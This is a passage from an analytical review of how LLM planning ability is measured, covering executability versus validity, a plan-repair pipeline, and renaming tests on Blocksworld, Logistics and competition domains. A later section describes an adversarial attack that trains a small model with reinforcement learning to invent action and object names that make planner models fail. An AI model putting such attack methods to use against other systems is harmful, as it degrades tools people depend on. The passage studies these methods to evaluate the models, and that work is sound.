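The most extreme result is in the preprint of the study (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024). When a version of the model that reasoned by writing out the state was tested on planning domains absent from its training, 100% of its plans were executable but none reached the goal. Perhaps it applied unfamiliar preconditions correctly but could not work out which actions would help. It could also have written plans so short or cautious that every step was executable. Distinguishing these explanations requires the length and content of the plans as well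 as the executability rate. Writing out the state also did not improve executability on longer plans, where keeping track of the facts should matter most.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes plans, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce plans like those that scored well, improved both measures, particularly on longer problems. The score was based on the longest contiguous common subsequence, the longest unbroken run of actions that the model's plan shares with a reference plan. This gives partial credit. An all-or-nothing score for validity would give the model little to learn from on a difficult task, because nearly all of its attempts would score zero.

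But a shared run doesn't measure executability. Suppose the reference plan is L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2. The plan L1 L2 D1 D2 U1 U2 is valid, but it has no pair of consecutive actions in common with the reference, so its longest shared run is a single action. The plan L1 D1 U1 L2 U2 D2 can't be carried out, because it unloads truck 2 before the truck leaves the depot, yet it shares a run of four actions. To the extent that the score depends on shared runs, it reflects similarity to the reference order as well as executability.

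The improvement is still real, because the researchers measured executability and validity separately from this score. It is unclear how much of it comes from better state tracking and how much from closer imitation of typical plans. In the preprint, 51.3% of the model's plans were executable after reinforcement learning, so about half still failed before the goal check. The training also used 10% of the longer tasks, so practice on long plans may account for some of the gain.

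### Written reasoning without extra training

Larger general-purpose models do not show the same split between executability and validity. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 40 solvable tasks, written in ordinary English and drawn from five domains. The next table compares the results of asking for a plan directly with those of asking the model to reason in writing first.

| Model | Direct: executable | Direct: valid | With reasoning: executable | With reasoning: valid |
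|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 57.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

In three of the four models, written reasoning raised executability and validity by similar amounts. Almost every executable plan from these models also reached the goal, so avoiding precondition violations was usually enough to produce a valid plan.

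Flash-Lite was different. It wrote 18 executable plans when asked directly, 8 of which missed the goal, and 11 with written reasoning, 2 of which missed the goal. Its executability fell by 17.5 points, but it solved only one fewer task, so judging by executability alone would exaggerate how much reasoning hurt its planning.

These comparisons rest on one run per model and 40 tasks, and none of the differences from direct prompting was statistically significant after Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The results give reason to doubt that written reasoning generally improves executability alone, but they don't show how large its effect is. The models in the earlier training study had also learned a particular way of planning, which may not resemble how GPT-4o reasons when asked to think step by step.

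Across six ways of prompting in the 2026 study, 89% of the failed plans contained an impossible action, while only 1.3% of outputs were malformed. In VirtualHome, by contrast, wording caused many of the failures. The 2026 prompts listed the available actions and specified the format, so the models had much less to infer.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none had the long built-in reasoning of later systems. The frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested solve many hard tasks, which requires executable plans, so the low executability rates here do not apply to the best models of 2026.

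### What an executable plan is evidence for

A planner can avoid impossible actions without pursuing the goal. For example, a program could pick at random among the currently possible actions in the two-truck task, using each of the six actions at most once, and stop when none is left. Its executability rate is 100%. Each truck has an even chance of loading before it leaves, so the program delivers both packages, and therefore succeeds, 25% of the time. It applies every precondition correctly because it can check the current state, but it does no planning.

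A model can also score higher on executability by attempting fewer actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models that acted one step at a time, and any impossible action ended the attempt. When a second call to GPT-4o mini reviewed each proposed action, the model's executability rose from 20% to 30%, but its success fell from 7.5% to zero. Rejected proposals used up the limited number of turns, so the model probably avoided some impossible actions because it didn't get very far.

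Plan length can change which model scores higher on executability. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved 63% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out a larger share of its planned actions before breaking a rule, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer plans.

One error is enough to make a mostly sensible plan inexecutable. The hardest solvable Logistics task tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues needs at least 63 actions. Even a model that rarely loses track of the state would often make an error somewhere in a plan that long, and the executability rate would not distinguish its failures from those of a model that went wrong at the first step.

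An executable plan is therefore evidence that the model fitted the steps to their preconditions, but the evidence is weaker if the model could easily have produced the plan another way. Chance is unlikely to explain repeated success, because few random arrangements of the two-truck actions are executable. Following the familiar "load, drive, unload" script is a much more plausible explanation, so success is stronger evidence on tasks where that script fails, such as the version with package 1 already in the truck.

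Results on such altered tasks would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of two simple programs, one that copies the example plan and one that makes random legal moves. If a model beats the copying program on executability and the random program on validity, neither copying nor random moves can explain its performance.

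## Where failed plans break and whether simple edits repair them

The executability rate doesn't show where a plan breaks, so Armony and colleagues built a pipeline that records how far each plan runs, how closely it resembles a valid plan, and how much editing it would need to become valid. They applied it to one group of models in 2025 and to a newer group for the October 2026 revision of their paper. They report "no clear evidence of logical derivation or state-tracking", but several of their figures have simpler explanations.

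### One plan through the pipeline

The last executable action (LEA) is k/n, where n is the number of actions in the plan and k is the number that run before the first violation. The two-truck plan D1 L1 U1 L2 D2 U2 has an LEA of 1/6, because only D1 runs before L1 fails.

The other measures need a reference plan. A planning program generates several valid plans for the task, and the pipeline selects the one most similar to the model's. This is fairer than using a single fixed answer, though a task with many equivalent action orders can have more valid plans than the program lists.

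The paper's worked example has three blocks. Block c sits on block a, block b is on the table, and the shortest solution is to pick up b and stack it on c. The model's plan has four steps:

| Step | Reference plan | Model's plan | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack c from a | pick up c | Same action | 0.28 |
| 2 | stack c on a | stack c on a | Correct | 1.00 |
| 3 | pick up b | stack b on c | Misplaced | 0.50 |
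| 4 | stack b on c | stack a on b | Different action | 0.09 |

The reference plan takes c off a and puts it straight back, which is pointless but valid. The pipeline chose it because it resembles the model's plan.

A step is "correct" if the reference has the same step in the same position, and "misplaced" if the reference has it elsewhere. It is "same action" if it differs from its paired reference step only in the blocks, as "pick up c" differs from "pick up b". The pipeline pairs the remaining steps by how similar their action names are in meaning, and labels surplus steps "redundant".

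The model's plan has an LEA of 0. In Blocksworld, "pick up" works only for blocks on the table, and c is on a. The plan still earns a similarity score:

(1.87 + 1.33) / (2 × 4) = 0.40

The 1.87 is the sum of the last column. The 1.33 is the credit for shared sequences. It equals two thirds of the length of the longest unbroken run the plans have in common (one step) plus one third of the length of the longest sequence they share when gaps are allowed (two steps).

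The plan then goes through two mechanical edits. The first rotates it by moving steps from the front to the back, and the second renames the blocks consistently. In the example, rotating by two steps gives "stack b on c, stack a on b, pick up c, stack c on a". Renaming a to c, b to a and c to b then gives "stack a on b, stack c on a, pick up b, stack b on c". Three of the four steps now match the reference, and the similarity score rises to 0.77. The plan's final score is the average of 0.40 and 0.77, or 0.59.

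The pipeline also counts how many steps it must move, replace, add or remove to turn the plan into the reference. The original plan needs three edits, while the rotated and renamed version needs one. The LEA of the rotated and renamed version is still 0 because the hand holds nothing to stack.

Another edit keeps only the steps that the plan shares with the reference. In the published example, this leaves "pick up b, stack b on c", which is the shortest solution. By the paper's definition, the shared sequence should also include "stack c on a", which is impossible at that point. The paper does not explain why that step disappears.

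Finally, the pipeline finds the last point up to which the model's plan and the reference pass through the same states, and runs Fast Downward, a classical planner, from there to complete the task. In the example, that point is the starting state, so Fast Downward generates the whole plan.

### The 2026 results

Armony and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and four small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each model received 100 tasks from each of five sets: Blocksworld with three blocks, Blocksworld with more blocks, Logistics, Elevator and Satellite. Each task came in four forms. One was in PDDL with a worked example, and the other three were in English with no example, one example, or an example that writes out the state after every action.

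That should have produced 16,000 plans. The researchers discarded 5,479 cases in which the model timed out, wrote nothing or wrote something the software could not read as a plan. About a third of the remaining 10,521 plans were valid. If the discarded cases count as failures, the share falls to about 22%.

On average, 3.55 actions per plan were executable, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. About half of the plans ran to the end and 38.92% failed at the first action, so the typical plan did not run for three or four steps and then break. First-action failures made up 58.3% of invalid plans, which include executable plans that missed the goal, and roughly three quarters of plans that could not be executed.

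The models look just as bad when measured by how much work they leave to the planner. Fast Downward had to start from the beginning for 60.46% of plans. But a valid plan in an unusual order gets little credit on this measure. With PDDL prompts on Satellite, all of GPT-6 Sol's plans were valid, yet on average only 0.39 steps per plan counted as progress that agreed with the reference. In the two-truck task, a model that loads package 2 first can get no credit if the reference loads package 1 first, because the states differ from then on.

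### Why so many plans fail at the first action

Armony and colleagues infer from the early failures that the models produce "superficially plausible actions" and do not reason about which actions are possible. If a model merely slipped now and then, its errors should be spread along the plan. Suppose that plans have 9.47 steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability q, and that half of all plans are executable. Then:

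q = 0.5^(1/9.47) ≈ 0.93

share of failures at the first action = (1 − q) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.14

The observed share is more than five times as high, so occasional slips at a constant rate cannot explain the results.

A failure to track the state cannot explain errors in the first action either, because nothing has changed yet and the prompt lists every fact that holds. A model that starts with an impossible action has misread the starting state, misapplied a precondition or used the wrong name for an action. The worked example could be any of these. In everyday English, lifting block c off block a is picking it up, but the simulator calls that "unstack". Errors in state tracking can only appear from the second action onwards, and LEA excludes everything after the first violation.

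It makes sense to ignore the rest of a plan after its first impossible action. Kumar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that such an action leaves the next state undefined, so later errors may be consequences of the first one. The drawback is that a plan with a single misread fact at the start gets the same LEA as complete nonsense.

Formatting or a mix-up of tasks probably accounts for many of the first-action failures. The table shows the share of valid plans on the harder Blocksworld tasks.

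| Model | English, one example | English, with states written out | PDDL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models that solve nearly every task in two formats solve none in the third. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 in 2023 did better with an English example (34%) than in PDDL (12.5%). It seems unlikely that the 2026 models are less able to read the English version.

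The results in the first column are also identical across the three models on every published measure, including an average of 12.85 edits per plan. Models from three companies are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes, but they could easily give the same correct answers. If the software checked those answers against the wrong tasks, it would produce scores like these. A copying error in the results would also explain the match, which Armony and colleagues do not discuss.

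Logistics has a similar problem. All three English formats averaged 0.00, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Logistics task in PDDL. GPT-4 had solved 14% with an English example.

Five combinations of task set and prompt have an average LEA of 0.02 or less: harder Blocksworld with the two plain English prompts, and Logistics with all three English prompts. If the usual third of their plans were discarded, these combinations account for about 2,600 of the roughly 4,100 first-action failures. Leaving them out would reduce the first-action failure rate from 39% of plans to about 19%. First-action failures would still be about half of the remaining inexecutable plans, well above 14%.

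**Averaging strong and weak models** can produce much of that excess. If half the plans came from a model that never errs and half from a model that gets each step right half the time, about half of all plans would be executable. Half of the failures would happen at the first action, even though each model has the same error rate at every step. The real mixture is nearly as uneven. On the three-block tasks, all plans from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were executable, compared with between 26% and 36% for the four small models.

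The three-block results for those small models allow a cleaner check because each model can be compared with its own error rate. On average, each model's inexecutable plans broke 19% to 23% of the way through. A constant error rate over five steps would give about 30%. The plans therefore break early more often than a constant error rate predicts, but the difference is modest, and variation in task difficulty would also make early breaks more common.

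### Failing to use the rules in the prompt

Kumar and Cohen offer another explanation for impossible actions. They suspect that models don't consistently use the rules and facts in the prompt, even when they could apply them. Their method finds the first impossible action in a model's plan for a practice task, identifies which actions were possible at that point, and adds this to the prompt as a one-line example. After 60 practice tasks, the prompt stays fixed and the model attempts new tasks without help.

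With these corrections, the share of executable plans from DeepSeek V3 rose from 50% to 68% in five-block Blocksworld, and the share that also reached the goal rose from 48% to 66%. In an 8×8 grid with walls, the executable share rose from 40% to 89%. The corrections took about 2,000 characters. Adding 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar tasks gave an executable share of only 21%.

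The grid result partly reflects new information about the map. Even without the drawing of the grid, the corrections raised the executable share from 19% to 73%, so the model must have used them to work out where the walls were. Blocksworld is better evidence, because its rules are the same in every task and the prompt already described them. The examples probably helped DeepSeek V3 apply preconditions it had previously overlooked, since a few dozen short examples in a prompt cannot give a model a new mechanism for tracking states.

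Plans that followed the rules did not always reach the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the corrections raised the share of plans that could be executed from 19% to 46%, but the share that succeeded rose only from 13% to 20%. Kumar and Cohen suggest that avoiding dead ends, such as a box stuck in a corner, requires looking several moves ahead, which a model cannot learn from a correction about one step.

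### Satellite: executable plans that miss the goal

In the Satellite tasks, satellites must point their instruments at targets and take images. When the prompt asked models to write out the state after each action, 96% of their plans were executable but only 17% were valid. With PDDL prompts, 65% were executable and 57% were valid. Writing out the state seems to have helped models obey the rules while making them much worse at reaching the goal.

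Part of the contrast comes from which models contributed plans. Three of the four small models contributed no state-tracking plans on Satellite, so the 96% comes almost entirely from the stronger models. Those three did contribute plans with PDDL prompts, which lowered the average. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged LEAs of 0.88 to 1.00 with PDDL prompts, close to their 0.96 to 1.00 with the state-tracking prompt.

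The drop in valid plans is real for all three, however, and shows up behind a strange coincidence. Armony and colleagues report a success rate of exactly 0.39 on Satellite for each of these models. Their appendix gives the results by prompt:

| Model | PDDL | English, one example | English, with states | English, no example | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
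| GPT-6 Sol | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The three averages all happen to round to 39%. Two of the models solved nearly every task in PDDL, and none solved more than about a third of the tasks in English, so the matching averages don't indicate a shared limit. The overall figure mostly reflects how many of the prompts were in English.

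On its face, the 96% is evidence that these models kept track of the state, at least when they wrote it down. They could have missed the goals because of poor search or because the English prompt conveyed the goal badly. On Elevator, GPT-6 Sol solved every task with an ordinary English example and none with the state-tracking prompt, although all of its state-tracking plans were executable. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89% and 100% of the tasks with the state-tracking prompt. A general weakness in planning is unlikely to explain this pattern.

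Some plans may have been cut short. On the three-block tasks with an English example, every action that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote was executable and matched the reference, but only 34% of its plans reached the goal, so the rest must have stopped before the end. With the state-tracking prompt, it solved all the tasks.

### Does an easy repair show that a plan was copied?

Armony and colleagues use rotation and renaming to look for copying. They reason that if a model matches patterns and has reproduced a plan for a similar problem, simple transformations should often make that plan valid for the current problem. Such edits often helped with the older models' plans, which the researchers take as a sign that those models replicated or adapted examples from their training or the prompt.

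An easy repair may have causes other than copying. A model that worked out every step correctly but confused two blocks when reading the task would produce a plan that renaming fixes. The test can also miss copying, because a plan borrowed from a problem with a different structure, or combined from several plans, would stay invalid however the blocks were renamed.

Short tasks are also a problem because almost any fragment of a plan can be edited into a solution. In the worked example, the model tried to pick up c and stack it on a, where it already was. Renaming changed this to picking up b and stacking it on c. Any plan with the steps "pick up x, stack x on y" would have yielded the same solution. A four-step plan with three blocks has 4 × 6 = 24 combinations of rotation and renaming. The pipeline uses a valid plan to choose among them and to decide which steps to keep.

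Deleting surplus steps alone accounts for much of the improvement. With one English example, 20% of Gemma 4 12B's three-block plans were valid. Rotation and renaming raised this to 24%, as did trimming each plan to the steps it shared with the reference, and doing both raised it to 28%. For Gemma 4 26B with PDDL prompts, rotation and renaming left the rate at 23%, whereas trimming alone raised it to 40%. The plans that trimming repaired already contained a solution with the right blocks, plus steps that made the plan invalid. A model that recites "load, drive, unload" when the package is already aboard would make that kind of error, but so would one that works out a plan and adds a needless step.

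A baseline would help separate these possibilities. Valmeekam and colleagues used one in 2023, when they gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans. They compared the number of search steps LPG needed when it started from GPT-4's plan, an empty plan, and a random plan of the same length.

| Domain | GPT-4's plan | Empty plan | Random plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.9 | 15.8 | 20.1 |
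| Logistics | 51.3 | 77.5 | 144.4 |

GPT-4's plans were clearly better starting points than random ones. However, the averages appear to include plans that were already valid, which would need little or no repair. If those plans needed none, the failed Blocksworld plans took about 13.5 steps to repair on average, only slightly fewer than starting from nothing. The failed Logistics plans took about 60, still well below the 77.5 needed when starting from nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues loosely compare the model's role to "retrieving a potentially useful plan case", which the planner then adapts, but the results would look much the same if GPT-4 had derived the plans imperfectly instead of retrieving them.

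Changing the example in the prompt is a more direct test of copying. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with Instruct-GPT3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and its accuracy fell. They concluded that it relied mainly on pattern matching. But they used tasks it had already solved with the original prompt, so its accuracy was likely to fall somewhat anyway.

### Why repairs help newer models less

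The edits raised the success rate less for the 2026 models than for the 2025 ones. The next table shows the increase by length of the shortest valid plan. The first two columns of results cover only three-block Blocksworld and Logistics.

| Shortest valid plan | 2025 models | 2026 models | 2026 models, all five task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 27.6% | 11.1% | 16% |
| 4 steps | 17.7% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
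| 6 steps | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 steps | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0% |

Armony and colleagues suggest that LLMs in general may now plan differently, with newer models relying less on adapted examples. The steep decline with length is consistent with the concern that plans for short tasks are the easiest to repair by chance.

These percentages are relative to the original success rate, so the 16% in the last column is a rise from 0.61 to 0.71. Better models have fewer failed plans to repair, so they will show smaller gains even if their failures are just as repairable. Measuring the share of failed plans that became valid avoids this problem. On the three-block tasks, that share fell from about 14% for the 2025 models to about 5% for the 2026 models, so the decline in gains is not just an effect of the higher starting success rate.

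But the models that failed were also different. In 2025, the edits repaired about 23% of OpenAI's o3-mini failures and 13% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's across the two domains. Three of the four leading models of 2026 made no mistakes that needed repair on the three-block problems. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote plans that stopped early, and rotating and renaming cannot add missing steps. Among small open models, the repaired share changed less, from 5–8% in 2025 to 3–5% in 2026.

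The suspicious Blocksworld results may accidentally test the repair method. If the three leading models did give correct answers to the wrong tasks, their plans were valid solutions to similar problems, which is what the repair should detect. Yet the edits made only 3% of those plans valid. In that case, a low repair rate on tasks of that length would provide almost no evidence about whether a model had copied its plan.

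## Renaming the actions and objects

Obfuscation, the renaming test Kambhampati relies on, changes the names of actions, facts and objects before the model sees the task. The repair test in the previous section renamed blocks after the model had written its plan. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, Drew McDermott included obfuscated tasks in the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners had no built-in knowledge of particular domains.

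### The drive action under other names

In the two-truck task, suppose that "drive" becomes "qmz", "at" becomes "rek", "truck" becomes "wib" and "place" becomes "lod". The drive action then looks like this:

```
(:action qmz
 :parameters (?x - wib ?y ?z - lod)
 :precondition (rek ?x ?y)
 :effect (and (rek ?x ?z) (not (rek ?x ?y))))
```

D1, which drives truck 1 from the depot to the harbour, might become "qmz a7 b2 b5". The placeholders change too, because "?from" and "?to" would reveal that something moves. The words with a colon stay the same because they belong to PDDL and not to the task.

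The renaming f must never give two things the same name. If it doesn't, an action a is possible in a state s exactly when its renamed version is possible in the renamed state:

pre(a) ⊆ s if and only if f(pre(a)) ⊆ f(s)

The states that follow also match:

f((s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)) = (f(s) \ f(del(a))) ∪ f(add(a))

Applying this to each action in turn shows that a plan is valid exactly when its renamed version is. The two-truck task therefore has the same 20 valid orders after renaming. A classical planner uses names only to check whether they match, so it can solve the same tasks as before.

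The new names can be meaningless random strings or deceptive words that mean something else, such as "feast" for the drive action.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview

Valmeekam and colleagues tried both kinds of name in 2023. In their deceptive version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is "attack", unstacking one is "feast", and an empty hand is "harmony". The table shows how many of 600 tasks GPT-4 solved when they were written in ordinary English sentences.

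| Prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example with the states written out | 214 | 54 | not tested |

They concluded that whatever success the models had was probably pattern matching.

For GPT-4, that conclusion holds up fairly well. A few extra errors could not have caused a collapse this large. On an eight-step plan with independent errors, the accuracy of each step would have to fall from about 88% to 45% for successes to drop from 210 to 1. The failed plans were also not close to correct. When the repair planner LPG started from GPT-4's plans for the deceptive tasks, it needed 16.1 search steps on average, slightly more than the 15.8 it needed when starting from scratch. With VAL's error messages as feedback, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that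 it had failed at first, but for only 5 of 50 deceptive ones.

Writing out the states raised the score on deceptive names from 26 to 54, so GPT-4 could make some use of the rules when the prompt showed how.

When the names were changed, o1-preview did not collapse as earlier models had. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that, on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, the model solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with deceptive names and 37.3% with random ones. The names still mattered a great deal, but a model that solves more than a third of the tasks without meaningful words must be drawing on the rules or on similar puzzles it has seen.

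### Newer models on 360 competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the tasks could not have been in any model's training data. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and a planner's solutions to some of the tasks have more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of requirements for the plan. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked every plan. For the obfuscated version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

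| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, when the names were meaningful, and nearly as many when they were not. Its lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved 21 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) and 15 more in Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts), but 15 fewer in Rovers (collecting samples and images with planetary rovers). Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains where the same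 pattern of actions repeats.

After the renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks (a loss of 64), GPT-5 solved 26% fewer (a loss of 53) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Each model tried each task once, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss may be partly or wholly noise, but noise is unlikely to explain losses as large as the other two. Some scores rose after the renaming. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names and 35 with ordinary ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner tasks with random names and 31 with ordinary ones.

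No published renaming test appears to include GPT-6, a Claude 5 model or Gemini 4. Armony and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, but on tasks with ordinary names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are therefore the best available evidence of how current models perform on renamed tasks, and the trend in the table suggests that the newest models do at least as well.

### Did the model recognise the puzzle?

Random strings hide the words in a task but not its structure. Someone who knows Sokoban might still recognise it from rules about an agent pushing things around a grid. A model could likewise recognise the game, recall a strategy for it and translate that strategy into the new names.

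The Gemini models expose their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues searched it for signs that the models recognized the renamed domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their rules but never the other four. The next table gives the number of tasks solved with ordinary names, then with random ones.

| Domain | Did Gemini 3.1 Pro recognise it? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
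|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | Yes | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | Yes | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | No | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | No | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
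| Spanner | No | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |

Recognising the puzzles doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell so little after the renaming. If it had relied on recognition, it should have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost only seven tasks across those four domains, going from 141 to 134, and also lost seven across the four it did recognise, going from 104 to 97.

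The check can miss a strategy learned from elevator puzzles, because a model can apply one without mentioning elevators in its reasoning. The tasks were new, but the eight domains have been public since 2023 at the latest, and their rules may well have been in the training data.

The other two models show a different pattern, losing a larger share of their successes in the four domains that Gemini recognised. GPT-5 lost 30 of 73 in those domains and 23 of 132 in the others, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 of 50 and 26 of 107. Perhaps the ordinary names had helped these models retrieve well-known strategies for puzzles like Blocksworld and Sokoban, and they could not identify the puzzles without those names. The repetitive domains may also be easier to handle under strange names, since a model that works out one round of actions can repeat it.

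### Renaming a few words at a time

Debnath and colleagues (October 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
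| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The tasks were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the fall. With only 40 tasks, the changes between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows (52–80% and 26–55%) overlap slightly.

Qwen never refused to answer. The extra failures were malformed actions and actions with unmet preconditions, which Debnath and colleagues report together. Separating the two would be useful because the study's checker rejects any action name missing from the renamed files. An otherwise correct plan therefore fails if the model misspells a name or uses the original name "stack", and such a copying error would reveal little about whether the model understood the preconditions.

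The prompt also told Qwen to think through the states but write only the final plan, so it could not work out the new names in writing. With every name replaced, Qwen solved 16 tasks and GPT-4 solved none of 600, but Qwen's tasks were easier. Half of the tasks in the pool they came from needed four steps or fewer, and in about one in eight the goal was already satisfied at the start.

### Names chosen to cause failure

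Some names may be harder for a model than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to generate such names. They first trained it on 500 sets of names that had already caused many failures, then used reinforcement learning. The small model proposed a set of names, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to solve a task written with them, and the small model received a reward if the plan failed. It received a small extra reward for names whose meanings were far from the originals. They sometimes used another model to suggest, based on the failed reasoning, which kinds of name had caused trouble.

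Obadinma and Zhu then tested the names on four other reasoning models from 2025, using 250 tasks for each condition. A solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. The tasks came from Blocksworld and two kinds of small-grid task, one where the model has to walk up to a particular object and one where it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Each cell below gives the success rate on a single attempt with the original names, with random English words and with the trained model's names.

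| Model | Walk to object | Unlock door | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% → 94% → 29% | 83% → 73% → 14% | 89% → 56% → 33% |
| o4-mini | 100% → 94% → 60% | 93% → 57% → 16% | 92% → 44% → 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92% → 76% → 70% | 59% → 47% → 26% | 91% → 28% → 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% → 94% → 81% | 83% → 80% → 55% | 93% → 21% → 12% |

The abstract describes drops of over 70%, which is accurate for some combinations but not others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 83% of its successes on the door task, but gpt-oss-120b lost only 17% on the walking task. In Blocksworld, random words caused most of the drop, and the trained names added 4 to 23 points to it. For DeepSeek-R1 on the grid tasks, the trained names caused a severe drop and random words only a small one.

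The effect of renaming also depended on the help the model had during planning. When DeepSeek-R1 chose one action at a time and learned its new position after each, its success on the walking task fell only from 100% to 92%. When it had to write a program to find the plan, its success on the door task fell from 98% to 3%. The program was supposed to do the search, so the model probably had trouble turning the description into code.

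These results show that none of the four models treats names as interchangeable labels. The attack used no knowledge of these models, yet it lowered the performance of all four, which suggests that they share some weaknesses. Because the attack searches for the worst case, the results don't indicate how often a model would fail on names used in practice.

The names are strange. One Blocksworld set includes "magnificentratificationofsocks", "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically" and "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests". The last two are blocks, and a person would also struggle to tell them apart. But length alone does not explain the failures. On the walking task, the trained names that nearly always caused failure averaged 11 characters, while those that rarely did averaged 16.

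In its reasoning on that Blocksworld task, DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the first action in its plan was impossible because the required fact was missing from the starting state. It raised the possibility that the task contained a mistake, then submitted the plan anyway. It had applied the precondition correctly but failed to find a plan that met it.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked models to replace the strange names with sensible ones and then solve the translated task. On the walking task, o4-mini's success rose from 60% to 98%. They take this as evidence that the models understand the renamed tasks but cannot use that understanding while planning. The Blocksworld results are weaker. DeepSeek-R1's success rose from 33% to 55%. A second model judged that only 53% of its translated names matched the originals in meaning, and the check was lenient enough that 30% of the strange names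 had also passed it. Restoring familiar words makes the task easier to read but also brings back any shortcuts those words provide, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the model had been missing.

### Lost shortcuts and harder reading

A drop in performance after renaming may reflect the loss of a shortcut, a prompt that is harder to read, or both. Even a model that derives its plan from the rules has to keep track of the fact that "rek" means being somewhere, refer to the rules more often, and override the usual meanings of words like "attack".

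Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, provide the best evidence for separating these effects. They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the same kind of four-block puzzle under 20 different sets of names. Here are some of the results:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original names | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
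| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
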